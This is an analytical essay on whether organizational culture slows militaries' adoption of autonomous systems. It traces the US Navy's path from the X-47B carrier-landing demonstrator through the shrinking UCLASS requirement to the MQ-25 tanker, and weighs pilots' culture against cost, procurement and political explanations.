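# Organizational culture as a brake on deploying autonomous systems

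## How could an organization's culture slow a machine that works?

Organizational culture is the set of assumptions that people in an organization share about what its work is, what counts as doing it well, and who deserves status. Scholars of management and of war use it to explain why organizations sometimes pay for a capable machine, watch it work, and then give it a lesser job or leave it aside. A much-debated example is the US Navy's experimental X-47B drone, which landed itself on an aircraft carrier in 2013. The drone the Navy went on to buy for its carriers, the MQ-25, is a tanker that refuels crewed jets. Culture may explain that choice, but so may price, or the Navy may have had no pressing need for a drone that did more.

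Howard-Grenville, Bertels and Boren (2023), writing about regulatory agencies, distinguish between culture as shared values, as the mental frames through which people see the world, and as a stock of habitual actions. They treat these views as complementary. Members of a fighter squadron, for example, may prize daring, see most military problems as problems for fighters, and have a well-drilled way of attacking them. In *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture* (1984), the organizational psychologist Edgar Schein argued that assumptions underlie all of these. When a group's solutions to its early problems work well enough, members stop questioning them and teach them to newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think and feel. Such a culture is hard to change because its assumptions grew out of solutions that worked.

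Each armed service has a culture in this sense, and so do communities inside a service, such as fighter pilots or submariners. Professional identity is the personal side of culture, a person's sense of who they are that comes from their skilled work and the group that does it. Carl Builder, who wrote a well-known 1989 study of the American services, described how identity can steer a whole institution. *Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015* (Grant, 2020) summarizes his argument that pilots care about flying and will protect the Air Force as a place where pilots fly. Builder thought this explained why the Air Force of the 1950s at first showed little interest in intercontinental missiles, which have no pilots, despite an obvious Soviet threat.

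### Uncrewed and autonomous machines

People often confuse uncrewed machines, which have nobody aboard, with autonomous systems, which choose and carry out actions toward a goal without step-by-step human control. The war in Ukraine shows the difference. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports that Russia and Ukraine each build millions of uncrewed systems a year, most of them small drones that a pilot steers using video from the drone's camera. Some carry software that recognizes targets, or that holds course toward a target the pilot has already picked if the radio link fails, but every one of these systems still needs at least one human pilot. One Ukrainian company supplies such guidance for about $300 a drone, and by one estimate that Steckler cites, AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20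 percent to 70–80 percent.

The cultural difference between remotely piloted and autonomous aircraft is how much of the job pilots lose. A remotely piloted aircraft takes them out of the cockpit and removes some of the job's danger and prestige, but they still fly, whereas an autonomous aircraft may leave them nothing to fly.

### Wilson's core tasks

Much of this debate draws on an argument the political scientist James Q. Wilson made in *Bureaucracy: What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It* (1989). He argued that organizations readily take up inventions that help with their core task, the work their members regard as their central job. They resist, to varying degrees, inventions that change what workers do and what managers control, even when an outsider thinks the value is obvious. *Innovation Lost* (2016), a National Defense University paper by Monte Turner and Douglas Wickert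 on the Navy's carrier drone, quotes his definition that "real innovations are those that alter core tasks." It also quotes his reason for expecting old agencies to be the hardest to change, which is that over the years the people doing the work shape it to be easier for themselves, so any change makes it harder for them.

An organization can resist a new machine without refusing it, as Wilson's naval example shows. Many navies bought airplanes before the Second World War, but most saw them as a better means of reconnaissance and launched them by catapult from battleships. The airplane served the battleship, and the officers who commanded battleships kept their place. The real change came when navies massed aircraft on carriers and treated aviation as a new form of naval warfare.

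The US Army did something similar with drones. In Iraq in 2006, it paired drones with Apache attack helicopters in a unit that constantly changed its equipment and methods. The colonel in command told Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, that the pairing raised mission success from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. In 2014 the Army began to experiment with the pairing again, as a stopgap while it gave up its old scout helicopters. It used the drone, a model called the Shadow, mainly to provide extra surveillance for the Apache crew. Two years later the general in charge of the Army's aviation center explained why he did not want many more drones: "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms."

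Turner and Wickert describe the difference using two terms that the business scholar Clayton Christensen popularized. A sustaining innovation improves the existing way of working, and a disruptive one replaces it or the people at its centre. The label depends on the job as much as on the machine, so the same drone can be sustaining when it scouts for a helicopter and disruptive when it replaces one.

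Wilson's argument implies that bureaucracies don't always want to grow. A policy consultant who blogs as davekasten collects Wilson's examples of agencies that turned down money or power because the new job clashed with the old one. Staff at the Social Security Administration had cheered longer working hours when their job was getting pension checks out on time, but they hated the disability program, which required them to judge who truly qualified. The FBI did not want funds for narcotics investigations, because agents could not solve drug trafficking the way they could solve a kidnapping. The Agriculture Department tried to give away food stamps, which made up two-thirds of its budget. These examples suggest that a military service that declines a well-funded drone is behaving normally.

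Two later observations fit the pattern. The economist John Kay points out that universities moved their communication, scheduling and presentations onto computers while courses and teaching methods stayed much the same. A 2009 book edited by Harvey Sapolsky, Benjamin Friedman and Brendan Green makes a similar argument about the American military after the Cold War. According to the summary in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Innovation in Military Organizations* (2005), the services readily adopted stealth, drones and precision weapons but did not change their doctrine, their official ideas about how to fight. That adoption is evidence against the claim that armed forces dislike drones as such.

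In *Reinventing Military Innovation* (2012), the strategist Edward Luttwak attributes armed forces' particular resistance to new technology to the lack of a market. A company that innovates too little loses customers, but a peacetime military gets no comparable signal. Luttwak thinks it uses this freedom to filter out or delay technology that threatens its structure and ethos.

### Four accounts of military innovation

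Wilson wrote about government agencies in general. Scholars of war have their own theories of how armed forces come to change, which the RAND Corporation analyst Adam Grissom sorted into four schools in 2006. Griffin (2017) uses the same division in *Military Innovation Studies*, a survey of the field. Since all four schools explain change, applying them here means asking what is missing when change does not happen.

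In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen argues that officers keep to the doctrine they know, and that it changes when political leaders, alarmed by a foreign threat, impose a new one with the help of "mavericks", unconventional officers willing to work with outsiders. He tested this theory on Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. If he is right, a military will be slow to adopt a machine that works when political leaders don't press for it, or when they do but find no officers to help them. The theory may fit the present less well than the 1930s. Grant traced ten Air Force and Navy drone programs from 1991 to 2015 and concluded that civilian leaders no longer have that much influence over the American services.

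Stephen Rosen argues in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that the contest happens inside a single service. Its branches argue over what he called a new theory of victory, an account of what the next war will look like and how to win it. The new idea prevails only when younger officers who practise it can rise to command, which can take a generation. A drone that flies well today may therefore wait for years because the officers whose careers depend on it are still lieutenants. An investigator applying Rosen's account could check whether the service has given drone specialists a path to promotion.

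Owen Cote and Harvey Sapolsky stress rivalry between services. Their favourite case is Polaris, the missile that the US Navy put on submarines in 1960. Civilian officials wanted ballistic missiles quickly and wanted the Air Force to run them, according to the teaching notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Missiles, Ballistic and Cruise* (2005). The Navy and the Army feared for their futures and pushed alternatives, and the notes call Polaris "the right answer". Rivalry between services might work better than Rosen's rivalry within a service because it meets fewer institutional barriers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation*. Fighter pilots can deny resources to a drone unit in their own service, but they have much less influence over another service's budget. Carrier drones fit this argument awkwardly because only the Navy runs American aircraft carriers,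 although Air Force bombers compete for some of the same targets.

The cultural school, associated with Theo Farrell, Terry Terriff and Elizabeth Kier, studies how a service interprets the pressures that the other three schools describe. Kier examined the French army between the wars. When politicians cut conscripts' service to one year, French officers concluded that such men could fight only a slow, defensive, tightly controlled battle. Kier argued that this conclusion came from the officers' assumptions about what short-service soldiers could do, and that a different army could have interpreted the same law differently. Farrell and Terriff argued that militaries change when senior leaders reshape their culture, when an external shock forces them to, or when they imitate other professional militaries.

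Griffin reports that cultural research has largely dominated the field since, partly because Western armies struggling in Iraq and Afghanistan wanted to understand their own cultures and gave scholars of culture access and sometimes research funding. The explanation's popularity is therefore weak evidence that it is true. Griffin also discusses Grissom's main complaint, that all four schools take a top-down view. Soldiers in the field often adopt tools that headquarters neglects. Griffin cites work on the British army in Afghanistan suggesting that such improvisation can even slow the institution down, because a unit that copes on its own relieves headquarters of the pressure to learn.

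### Money and organizational change together

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that every major military innovation demands money and internal change, and that how fast a force adopts one depends on whether it can supply both. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. The internal change can include new units, training and careers, and the end of some old ones. Horowitz judged an organization's capacity for such change by how narrowly it defines its critical task, how much it spends on experiments, and how old it is.

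Horowitz's cases show that an innovation can require a lot of money but little reorganization, or the reverse. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal and required comparatively little reorganization, so money was the main obstacle. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, yet older armed groups with settled methods, such as the Provisional IRA, did not take it up. A rich organization can therefore be slow to adopt an innovation, and a poor one quick, depending on how much money and reorganization it requires. In Horowitz's theory both culture and budget can slow adoption, though arguments about drones often treat them as if only one could be the explanation.

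### Other reasons for delay

Steckler sorts the barriers to autonomous drones in the US military into eight groups: cultural inertia, technical problems, bureaucratic process, politics, industrial capacity, testing, the difficulty of fitting new systems to old ones, and oversight. Several of the others would delay a machine even in an organization with no cultural objection to it.

The technology may be immature. A drone can carry only a small computer, and the best object-detection software that runs on such hardware performs roughly 30 percent worse than its laboratory version. A successful demonstration also does not show how the machine will cope with smoke, jamming, or enemy decoys.

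Cost can keep a machine that passes every trial from being deployed. American rules keep Chinese components out of weapons, and one manufacturer estimates that this raises the price to a hundred times what foreign builders pay.

It is harder to judge how much the American services needed the drones they turned down. The ones they adopted in quantity, such as the Predator, are comparatively cheap and fly mainly in permissive airspace, where they meet little opposition. The services passed over stealthier designs meant for contested airspace, which modern missiles and fighters defend. The wars they were fighting gave them little need for such designs, so the choice is not clear evidence of prejudice. Grant found that programs succeeded when they answered a definite military problem and had steady funding, and that culture and ideas then strengthened or weakened the result. He also noticed that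 pilots started much of the early work on uncrewed aircraft, which one would not expect from Builder's account.

Procurement can make a program fail even when everyone at the top supports it. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. Steckler writes that it had delivered hundreds by the deadline. Officials who worked on it blamed the existing contracting arrangements that the services made them use, and the decision to put one drone's airframe and warhead under separate offices.

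Law and politics also matter. Wilson, despite his interest in culture, thought that outside constraints drive much of what government managers do. Legislatures, courts and interest groups control an agency's money, staff, equipment and goals. The Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and spend the money on a drone better able to survive electronic attack, but congressional committees have repeatedly blocked the move. Someone who knew only that the Air Force was trying to get rid of a drone could easily mistake its motive for pilots' prejudice.

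### A test for a cultural cause

Opposition alone is weak evidence about an organization's culture, because nearly every change provokes some. Herbert Kaufman, in *The Limits of Organizational Change* (1971), thought almost all changes harm someone, and expected people who see harm to themselves to resist as hard as they can. He added that some people resist without being able to name any harm, because they worry about consequences they cannot foresee. If people resist good and bad ideas alike, their resistance cannot show that an idea was good and the organization too set in its ways.

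Resistance can also be sound judgment. After the Army paired its Apaches with Shadow drones, units began leaving the Shadows at home when they deployed. One company commander told Steckler that his unit had more reliable and more lethal surveillance aircraft available in the country. The distrust matched the machine's reliability, which researchers call calibrated trust. Culture instead helped prolong the pairing. Steckler blames a system that rewards persistence and good news for keeping it going until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

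Complaints alone are not enough to show that culture is slowing a machine's adoption. A cultural explanation becomes likely when the machine works in conditions close to those of its real job, when the organization has a problem the machine would solve and can afford to buy it, and when the people who resist are the ones whose status or craft it threatens. The last and most important condition is that the same organization accepts similar machines that don't threaten status, since both kinds face the same budget office, procurement rules and legislature. This comparison is easy to get wrong, because the machines may differ in other ways. A tanker drone threatens pilots less than a strike drone does, but it may also be cheaper and simpler to build, in which case the comparison can't show whether culture or cost explains the difference.

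Turner and Wickert reached their conclusion about the Navy by elimination. They listed three explanations for failed innovation: the technology does not work or meets no need, the program lacks a path from research to purchase, or the organization clings to the status quo. They rejected the first two and blamed the third. That argument depends on the list being complete, and theirs does not list price separately.

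Culture can also bias any version of the test. Military officers write much of the requirement, the official statement of what a weapon must be able to do, and the requirement fixes the weapon's design and much of its cost. If those officers are pilots, their assumptions may already have shaped the finding that a drone is unnecessary or too expensive, so what looks like a rival explanation may be partly cultural. The test is therefore most reliable where someone outside the pilot community, such as an auditor or another service, has judged the need and the price independently.

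## How did a drone that could land on a carrier lead to a tanker?

Judging culture's role in the Navy's case requires knowing what the Navy wanted from its carrier drone at each stage and what the aircraft had shown by then. The drone's job changed several times between 1999 and 2016, and the largest cut to its combat role came before the carrier landing.

### A scout becomes a bomber, 1999–2006

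In 1999 the Navy and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began to study an uncrewed combat aircraft for carriers. They seem to have had a narrow job in mind. According to the Congressional Research Service's *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements* (2015), the drone would enter protected airspace and find targets for the crewed aircraft that followed. Crewed aircraft would still destroy air defences and jam radar. The aircraft maker Northrop Grumman built a small test plane, the X-47A, on its own initiative, which first flew in February 2003.

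The Air Force had a separate study under way with DARPA. On the last day of 2002 the Secretary of Defense's office ordered the Navy and the Air Force to merge their efforts, and the joint program that followed was much more ambitious. Its drones would drop precision bombs, attack air defences, jam radars and keep watch in "deep, denied enemy territory". On this account, the Navy first wanted a scout for crewed jets, and the Pentagon's civilian leaders added the strike role. That contrast may be too sharp, since the Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray* (2026) describes the 1999 aircraft as multi-mission.

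The Pentagon ended the joint program after three years, in its 2006 strategy review. It told the Air Force to develop a new bomber and the Navy to develop a longer-range carrier drone that could be refueled in the air. The Navy's drone still had to carry out surveillance and strikes in heavily defended areas.

### How the X-47B landed itself

The Navy first wanted proof that a jet-powered drone could operate from a carrier. In August 2007 it gave Northrop Grumman a six-year, $635.8 million contract for two X-47Bs, according to Aerospace America's *Was it wise or foolish for U.S. Navy to choose a refueling drone*. Navy budget papers later put the cost of the whole demonstration at $1.42 billion.

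The X-47B was as large as a real strike aircraft, with weapons bays for up to 4,500 pounds of bombs or missiles, and it had no tail, because tails reflect radar. But in 2011 the Navy confirmed that it would never arm the two X-47Bs, which were test beds for flying from ships.

Landing on a carrier is among the hardest things a naval pilot does. The ship moves forward while its deck pitches and rolls, and the aircraft must catch one of four steel cables, called wires, with a hook under its tail. Pilots aim for the third wire. They judge the approach by eye, using lights on the ship that show whether they are too high or too low.

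The X-47B used satellite navigation to land on the carrier. The ship and the aircraft each determined their own position, and the ship sent its position and motion to the aircraft over a radio data link. The aircraft's computers continually calculated its position relative to the ship and steered it down the correct path until its hook caught the wire. An operator on the ship watched and could break off the approach, but nobody flew the aircraft manually.

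On 14 May 2013 the carrier *George H.W. Bush* launched an X-47B by catapult. On 10 July an X-47B flew from Maryland and landed on the same ship, becoming the first uncrewed aircraft to make an arrested landing on a carrier at sea. It then landed a second time.

Aerospace America credits the X-47B with seven autonomous carrier landings, all on the third wire and within seven centimetres of the target, but that count excludes the attempts it abandoned. On the third attempt that July, one of the aircraft's three navigation systems failed. The other two detected the fault and alerted the operator, who broke off the landing as procedure required and sent the aircraft to an airfield at Wallops Island, Virginia. On 15 July the second X-47B also abandoned its landing because of technical trouble. The drones had completed two of four planned landings, when the Navy needed only one to meet the program's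 goal and the testers had hoped for three.

The Navy argued that catching the fault showed how reliable the system was. It showed that the system could fail safely, but Wallops was within reach. A carrier in mid-ocean may have no runway nearby, so frequent diversions there could lead to lost aircraft. Four attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the later trials went well. In August 2014 an X-47B worked alongside crewed Hornet fighters on the *Theodore Roosevelt*, with launches and landings 90 seconds apart.

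In April 2015 the X-47B completed the last main task of the demonstration by refuelling in flight. It steered its fuel probe into a basket on the end of a hose trailed by a Boeing 707 tanker and took on about 4,000 pounds of fuel. The trials did not include giving fuel to other aircraft, which later became the MQ-25's job. The Navy also never had the X-47B find or attack a target, and the drone's landing method relied on satellite signals and a radio link, both of which an enemy can try to jam.

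### The requirement shrinks

During the X-47B's first year of flying, the Pentagon approved the Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike (UCLASS) program to apply lessons from the X-47B to an operational aircraft. On 9 June 2011 the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the committee of senior officers that approves what the services may develop, endorsed a drone for surveillance and precision strike that could survive in highly contested airspace.

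U.S. Navy budget papers record that even then the Council gave instructions to trade endurance, payload, speed, sensors and survivability against one another to keep the drone affordable. By August 2012, contractors had draft requirements that focused on how long the drone could fly without refuelling, according to the trade magazine FlightGlobal.

The decisive change came on 19 December 2012, when the Council issued two new memoranda that shifted the program toward surveillance in permissive airspace, with a light strike role. The Council made affordability the first priority and capped the cost of the aircraft needed for one "orbit", a continuous patrol, at $150 million. The Congressional Research Service judged that the budget appeared to drive the change, and quoted the Pentagon's head of uncrewed warfare, who attributed the cut in strike capability to "fiscal realities".

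The Service's history sets out how the job changed:

| Version of the drone | Missions | Airspace |
|---|---|---|
| Navy study, 1999 | Surveillance | Protected |
| Joint program, 2003 | Surveillance, precision strike, attacks on air defences, jamming | Deep inside denied territory |
| Navy program, 2006 | Surveillance, precision strike, attacks on air defences | High-threat areas |
| UCLASS as approved, 2011 | Surveillance, precision strike, possibly attacks on air defences and jamming | Highly contested |
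| UCLASS request to industry, 2013 | Surveillance, counter-terrorism, light strike | Uncontested, or lightly contested at most |

The Navy sent companies the draft of that last request in April 2014.

The weapons load also fell sharply. Earlier plans had called for bays that could hold up to 24 bombs of 250 pounds each, or 6,000 pounds in all. FlightGlobal reported that under the new requirement, the drone would carry a 3,000-pound payload, including only 1,000 pounds of weapons.

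The Council made this cut almost seven months before the X-47B first landed on a carrier, and that success did not lead the Pentagon to restore its earlier ambitions. Officially, the Navy still expected the aircraft to gain capabilities. In January 2014, Navy Secretary Ray Mabus described the end state as an autonomous aircraft capable of precision strike in contested airspace, and he listed refuelling other aircraft among its later missions.

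### Fourteen hours without refuelling

An orbit keeps at least one aircraft over an area at all times. When one runs low on fuel, another must already be there, so each orbit needs more than one aircraft. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy UCLASS drone requirements leaked* (2013) explained that the $150 million covered all the drones needed for a 24-hour patrol 600 nautical miles from the carrier. If two aircraft could do it, each could cost $75 million.

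The Navy wanted two such orbits around the clock at 600 nautical miles, or one at 1,200. But a carrier normally launches and lands aircraft for only about 12 hours a day. An aircraft that takes off just before the deck closes has to stay up for the 12 hours until the deck reopens, wait while its replacement flies out, and then fly home. A jet takes somewhat more than an hour to fly 600 nautical miles each way, so the total is roughly 14 hours. A drone with less endurance would need to refuel from tankers, or the crew would have to open the deck at night.

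Endurance requires a lot of fuel and long, slender wings so that the aircraft burns it slowly. A carrier's deck limits how big the aircraft can be, so extra fuel takes space from weapons inside the body. Weapons can go under the wings, but they add drag and reflect radar there. An aircraft's shape and the path of air through its engine largely determine how visible it is on radar, and the most fuel-efficient shapes are seldom the stealthiest.

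Robert Martinage, an analyst at a Washington think tank and formerly a senior civilian in the Navy, made this argument to Congress in June 2014. In *Statement Before the House Armed Services Subcommittee on Seapower and Projection Forces* (Martinage, 2014), he said that a later version could not recover the lost stealth and payload, because both depend on the basic design.

Martinage proposed a drone that could carry 4,000 pounds of weapons internally and fly for 8 to 10 hours without refuelling, reaching 1,700 to 2,000 nautical miles from the ship. With refuelling, it could stay up for 24 to 48 hours. It could fly from a carrier 1,000 miles away, about the range of a Chinese anti-carrier missile, and still spend three or four hours over its target area. He also wanted it to carry about 20,000 pounds of fuel so that it could refuel crewed fighters when needed.

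Mark Andress, a Navy official responsible for surveillance, answered on cost. He told the same subcommittee that a 24-hour drone would be cheapest to operate but might not fit on a carrier, and that 14 hours was the longest endurance the Navy was confident would fit. An 8-hour drone would cost more than four times as much to operate over its life, according to the testimony reported in Breaking Defense's *Crunch Time For UCLASS* (2014).

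That comparison is for a drone whose main job is to patrol day and night. The calculation changes if its main job is to strike distant targets, so Andress and Martinage disagreed mostly about the mission. They also disagreed about how much the design could grow. The Navy's senior uniformed acquisition officer said that some companies' designs carried considerably more than 1,000 pounds and that technical solutions existed for adding stealth. Outsiders could not check either side's claims because the detailed requirements were classified, and Martinage had not seen them in full.

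### Congress asks for a strike aircraft

Congress mostly favored the strike aircraft. Randy Forbes, a Republican who chaired the House subcommittee, pointed out that the Navy was already buying two long-range surveillance aircraft, though neither could fly from a carrier. Only the 20 ageing B-2 bombers had the range, stealth and bomb load to strike deep inside well-defended airspace.

In the summer of 2014 the Pentagon delayed its formal request to industry while Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work reviewed the requirement. In March 2015 Senator John McCain, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote to the Defense Secretary to ask for a drone that could carry about 4,000 pounds of weapons into medium- to high-threat airspace.

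The argument delayed the main aircraft contract by about three years, from 2014 to 2017, according to *Unmanned Carrier-Based Aircraft System* (2016) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. In 2013 four companies had each received $15 million for early designs of the surveillance version. GAO concluded that switching to a strike aircraft would probably mean revisiting the designs, the technology and the budget. The program was complicated even without the dispute, because by GAO's count the Navy would have to integrate the drone with 22 other government systems, including the landing system.

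### The switch to a tanker

In February 2016 the Navy's budget proposal for fiscal year 2017 replaced UCLASS with a refuelling drone that would carry some surveillance equipment. The Navy soon named the aircraft the MQ-25 and put off any strike role to a possible later version. The announcement surprised even the congressional committees that plan defence spending. Critics, including Turner and Wickert, took it as evidence that the Navy was protecting its pilots.

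The House Armed Services Committee called the tanker a "slight variation" on the earlier plans, but worried that the Navy would leave strike capability out of an aircraft that might serve for 30 years. Keven Gambold, a consultant and former commander of a Predator drone squadron, compared the decision to designing a Formula 1 car and then buying a scooter.

A Pentagon specialist in naval programs, speaking anonymously to Aerospace America, said nobody could simply turn the X-47B into a strike aircraft because it was a prototype built to test landing and refuelling, with flight systems at least ten years old. He added that the Navy could not have delivered everything UCLASS called for within its budget and schedule. Admiral John Richardson, then head of the Navy, said he wanted a drone with a real mission aboard carriers soon, so the Navy could learn to work with one.

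The planned saving was smaller than it first looks. The Navy had intended to spend more than $3 billion developing UCLASS through fiscal year 2022, and now planned to spend more than $2 billion on the tanker through 2021. Aerospace America put the difference at $1 billion, but the two plans cover different years. Over five years, the tanker would cost about one-sixth less than the surveillance version. GAO's yearly figures for the tanker from 2017 to 2021 add up to $2.16 billion, and the U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2013) shows about $2.56 billion for UCLASS from 2014 to 2018, before inflation. These figures don't cover the stealthy strike aircraft that Congress wanted, which would probably have cost more.

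### The MQ-25 by December 2026

The Navy set few requirements for the tanker. GAO's *Navy Unmanned Aerial Refueling System* (2017) lists two key ones, that the drone operate from a carrier and that it refuel other aircraft in flight. The Navy later required it to deliver at least 14,000 pounds of fuel 500 nautical miles from the ship. That is roughly what a Super Hornet fighter can deliver when fitted out as a tanker, the job the MQ-25 is meant to take over.

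In October 2017 Northrop Grumman, which had built the X-47B, withdrew from the competition to build its successor, saying it could not work under the Navy's terms. Boeing won the contract in August 2018. Its own demonstrator first flew in September 2019 and in 2021 became the first drone to refuel another aircraft in flight.

The version the Navy is buying took much longer. It first flew on 25 April 2026, for about two hours, from an airport in Illinois. Naval Aviation News' *MQ-25A Stingray Achieves Successful First Flight, Advances Future of Naval Aviation* (2026) describes Navy and Boeing pilots directing it from a ground control station. The aircraft taxied, took off and landed by itself. In May the Navy approved low-rate production, a small first batch of aircraft built while testing continues.

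That approval came before the Pentagon's own testers had the evidence they wanted. DOT&E's *MQ-25 Stingray Carrier Based Unmanned Aerial System (CBUAS)*, a report from the office that oversees weapons testing, found too little data to judge whether the drone would be effective in service. Earlier, the Navy had proposed relying on flights of Boeing's demonstrator, which has a different fuel system and internal structure and flew with a different ground station. In 2023 the DoD Inspector General found that the Navy also planned to declare the MQ-25 ready for missions before full operational tests, because it considered the need for the tanker urgent. The Navy has therefore accepted extra risk to get this drone sooner.

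On 14 September 2026 the Navy gave Boeing a $562 million production contract. It covers three aircraft and parts for three more, with the first deliveries due in 2029, as Naval News' *U.S. Navy and Boeing Ink First Production Contract for MQ-25A Stingray* (2026) reports.

In October the Navy announced that the carrier *Ronald Reagan*, in the Pacific, had controlled an MQ-25 by satellite at Boeing's site in Illinois, more than 2,100 miles away. This was the first such connection from a carrier under way, according to Seapower's *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station* (2026), a Navy release. It tested the control network, and takeoffs and landings at sea are still to come.

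Boeing's demonstrator has already been aboard a carrier. D'Urso (2026), in *MQ-25 Stingray Demonstrator Seen Embarked on USS Nimitz*, identified it in Navy photographs from a June 2026 exercise in the Atlantic. The Navy's version has not yet been aboard one. Shephard's *US Navy's MQ-25 Stingray approaches carrier-integration tests* lists precision landings and flights in the airspace around a carrier as the next trials. In November 2026, Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom* described preparations for the Navy version's first trip to a ship.

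These steps come years later than the Navy planned. In March 2016 it expected the tanker to be in service by the mid-2020s, while Aerospace America gave 2023 as the earliest date and considered a date after 2024 more likely. When Boeing won the contract in 2018, the target was 2024. Defense One's *Navy's drone refueler notches first flight* (2026) reports that the target then moved to 2026, then 2027, and now February 2029. The Congressional Research Service counts from an original target of 2025, which makes the delay four years instead of five. The Navy still plans to declare the drone ready before flight tests finish, which it expects at the end of fiscal year 2029.

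The official explanations for the tanker's delay are production problems, supplier disruption during the pandemic, design and quality faults, and a strike. When UCLASS's requirements leaked in 2013, it was due by 2020. By 2015, it was expected no earlier than fiscal year 2022. The simpler tanker mission did not bring a drone to the fleet quickly, but UCLASS might well have been delayed as badly, so the dates don't show that the tanker was the slower choice.

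The price has not stayed low either. The Pentagon's 2026 estimate for the whole program is $19.4 billion, or $255.8 million for each of 76 aircraft, 67 of them for operations. That is far more than the $150 million UCLASS limit for all the drones in an orbit, but the limit covered only the cost of building the aircraft, while the MQ-25 estimate also includes development, construction on bases and a decade of inflation. GAO, which leaves out the construction, estimates $218 million each.

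The MQ-25's official mission is refuelling first and surveillance at sea second, but it may yet gain other roles. Aviation Week reports that the program is looking at wider roles, and Boeing has shown scale models of the aircraft carrying long-range anti-ship missiles. These would let an aircraft with little stealth attack ships while keeping some distance from their defences. The Navy has not made strike part of the official mission. The control station that it is installing on carriers should also run later drones.

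## Did naval aviators' culture cause the choice of a tanker?

In February 2016, the Navy replaced its surveillance and light-strike drone with a tanker. The change suited its fighter pilots, because a tanker extends the reach of their jets and leaves the attacking to them. Critics concluded that the pilots' culture had caused the change, but the official who made the decision said the Pentagon lacked the money and time for anything more ambitious.

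### The case against the aviators

Turner and Wickert made the charge most fully, within months of the announcement. They argued that the technology was ready, because the Navy had spent 15 years and more than $1 billion developing carrier drones, and that the program had kept its backing between research and purchase. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council had approved a strike drone in 2011, four companies wanted the contract, and Congress had more than doubled the Navy's funding request for fiscal year 2016. Having ruled out unready technology and lost backing, they blamed resistance inside the Navy.

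They also wrote that the tanker's only real function was to refuel crewed aircraft, which made it a modern counterpart to the scout planes that navies once catapulted from battleships. The same budget paid for more Super Hornets and sped up purchases of the F-35C, a stealth fighter built for carriers. Rear Admiral Michael Manazir, the director of air warfare on the Navy staff, saw roles for drones that kept the pilot at the centre. In 2013 he imagined a drone as big as the old Tomcat fighter that would refuel F-35Cs, and in March 2016 he described one F-35 pilot directing three drone wingmen.

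Turner and Wickert's argument is weakest on price, which they left out of their list of explanations. Yet they noted that stealth fighters with similar characteristics cost much more than the Council's cap allowed for each drone, which is a good reason to think the Navy could not buy the drone it first described. They also conceded that cultural influences had received little attention in the public debate, and they inferred the aviators' resistance mostly from the outcome.

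*Winged Luddites* (Spataro, Phillips-Levine and Tenbusch, 2022) explains how aviators could have brought about the choice of a tanker. The title refers to the English workers who smashed machines that threatened their livelihoods. Two of the three authors flew in Super Hornets and Spataro had commanded a drone squadron, so they were criticizing their own community. Aviators made up 26 percent of the Navy's admirals in 2015, and in 2022 they commanded five of its nine carrier strike groups. Promotion favours graduates of the Navy's fighter weapons and test pilot schools, who also write tactics, judge new equipment and train their successors. These graduates make up about 20 percent of naval aviators but held nearly 52 percent of the leadership posts in the authors' own air wing.

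Those figures show that aviators had influence, but not that they used it against the drone or that it decided anything in 2016. The article's most direct testimony comes from an unnamed Boeing employee, who said his company heard that its X-45 drone was expected to be "too good in key areas" and would hurt sales of the F-22 and F-35. But he was describing the joint program that ended in 2006, and he worked for the company whose drone lost. Fear of losing sales also need not have anything to do with pilots' identity. Spataro and colleagues themselves think that the arms industry lobbies mainly to protect money it has already spent.

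Randy Forbes, the House subcommittee chairman who wanted a strike drone, opened the 2014 hearing by comparing the drone to tanks, steamships and naval aviation, all of which established organizations had at first opposed (transcript in House Armed Services Committee, *Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike (UCLASS) Requirements Assessment*, 2015). People remember these cases because the new machine succeeded, so these cases cannot show how often an organization is right to refuse one. When the Navy announced the tanker, Forbes accepted that costs ruled out the more ambitious aircraft "for now", as Turner and Wickert report.

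### Robert Work's explanation

Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, says he made the decision in late 2015, in coordination with the Navy. He told Aerospace America that it ended six years of argument among three camps. One wanted a very expensive stealthy aircraft that could strike distant targets behind strong defences. The Obama White House wanted a less stealthy drone with even longer range to hunt terrorists. The Navy, by his account, wanted a drone to watch the area around the carrier, kept separate from crewed flight operations.

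Work asked what the Navy needed, and the Joint Chiefs and officials from the Navy and Pentagon answered "stealth". He then asked how soon they could have a drone at least as stealthy as the F-35C, and they told him that buying F-35Cs faster would be quicker. So he sped up F-35C purchases, looked into a longer-range Super Hornet, and chose a drone the Navy could afford, a tanker. It would cost much less than a stealthy strike drone and would free the Super Hornets being used to refuel other jets. It would also get uncrewed aircraft working with the rest of the air wing, so the Navy could move further "when and if the time was right and the money was there."

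Work had little reason to protect pilots. In 2007 he had co-written a report in favour of uncrewed combat aircraft, and Grant lists him among the officials who backed a drone for well-defended airspace. His choice is the best single piece of evidence that pilots' culture did not decide the matter. But that evidence is his own recollection of a decision that others had attacked, and it depends on estimates that officials gave him.

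His framing of the question also favored the jet, because an aircraft already in production will nearly always reach the fleet sooner than one not yet designed. But fielding an aircraft quickly was only part of the problem, because Chinese missiles were pushing carriers farther from their targets. Robert Martinage, the former Navy official who argued for a strike drone, told the House Armed Services Committee that a drone able to fly for 8 to 10 hours would have roughly three times the F-35C's combat radius. Tankers narrow that gap, but Spataro and colleagues say that China's missiles outrange even an air wing with the MQ-25.

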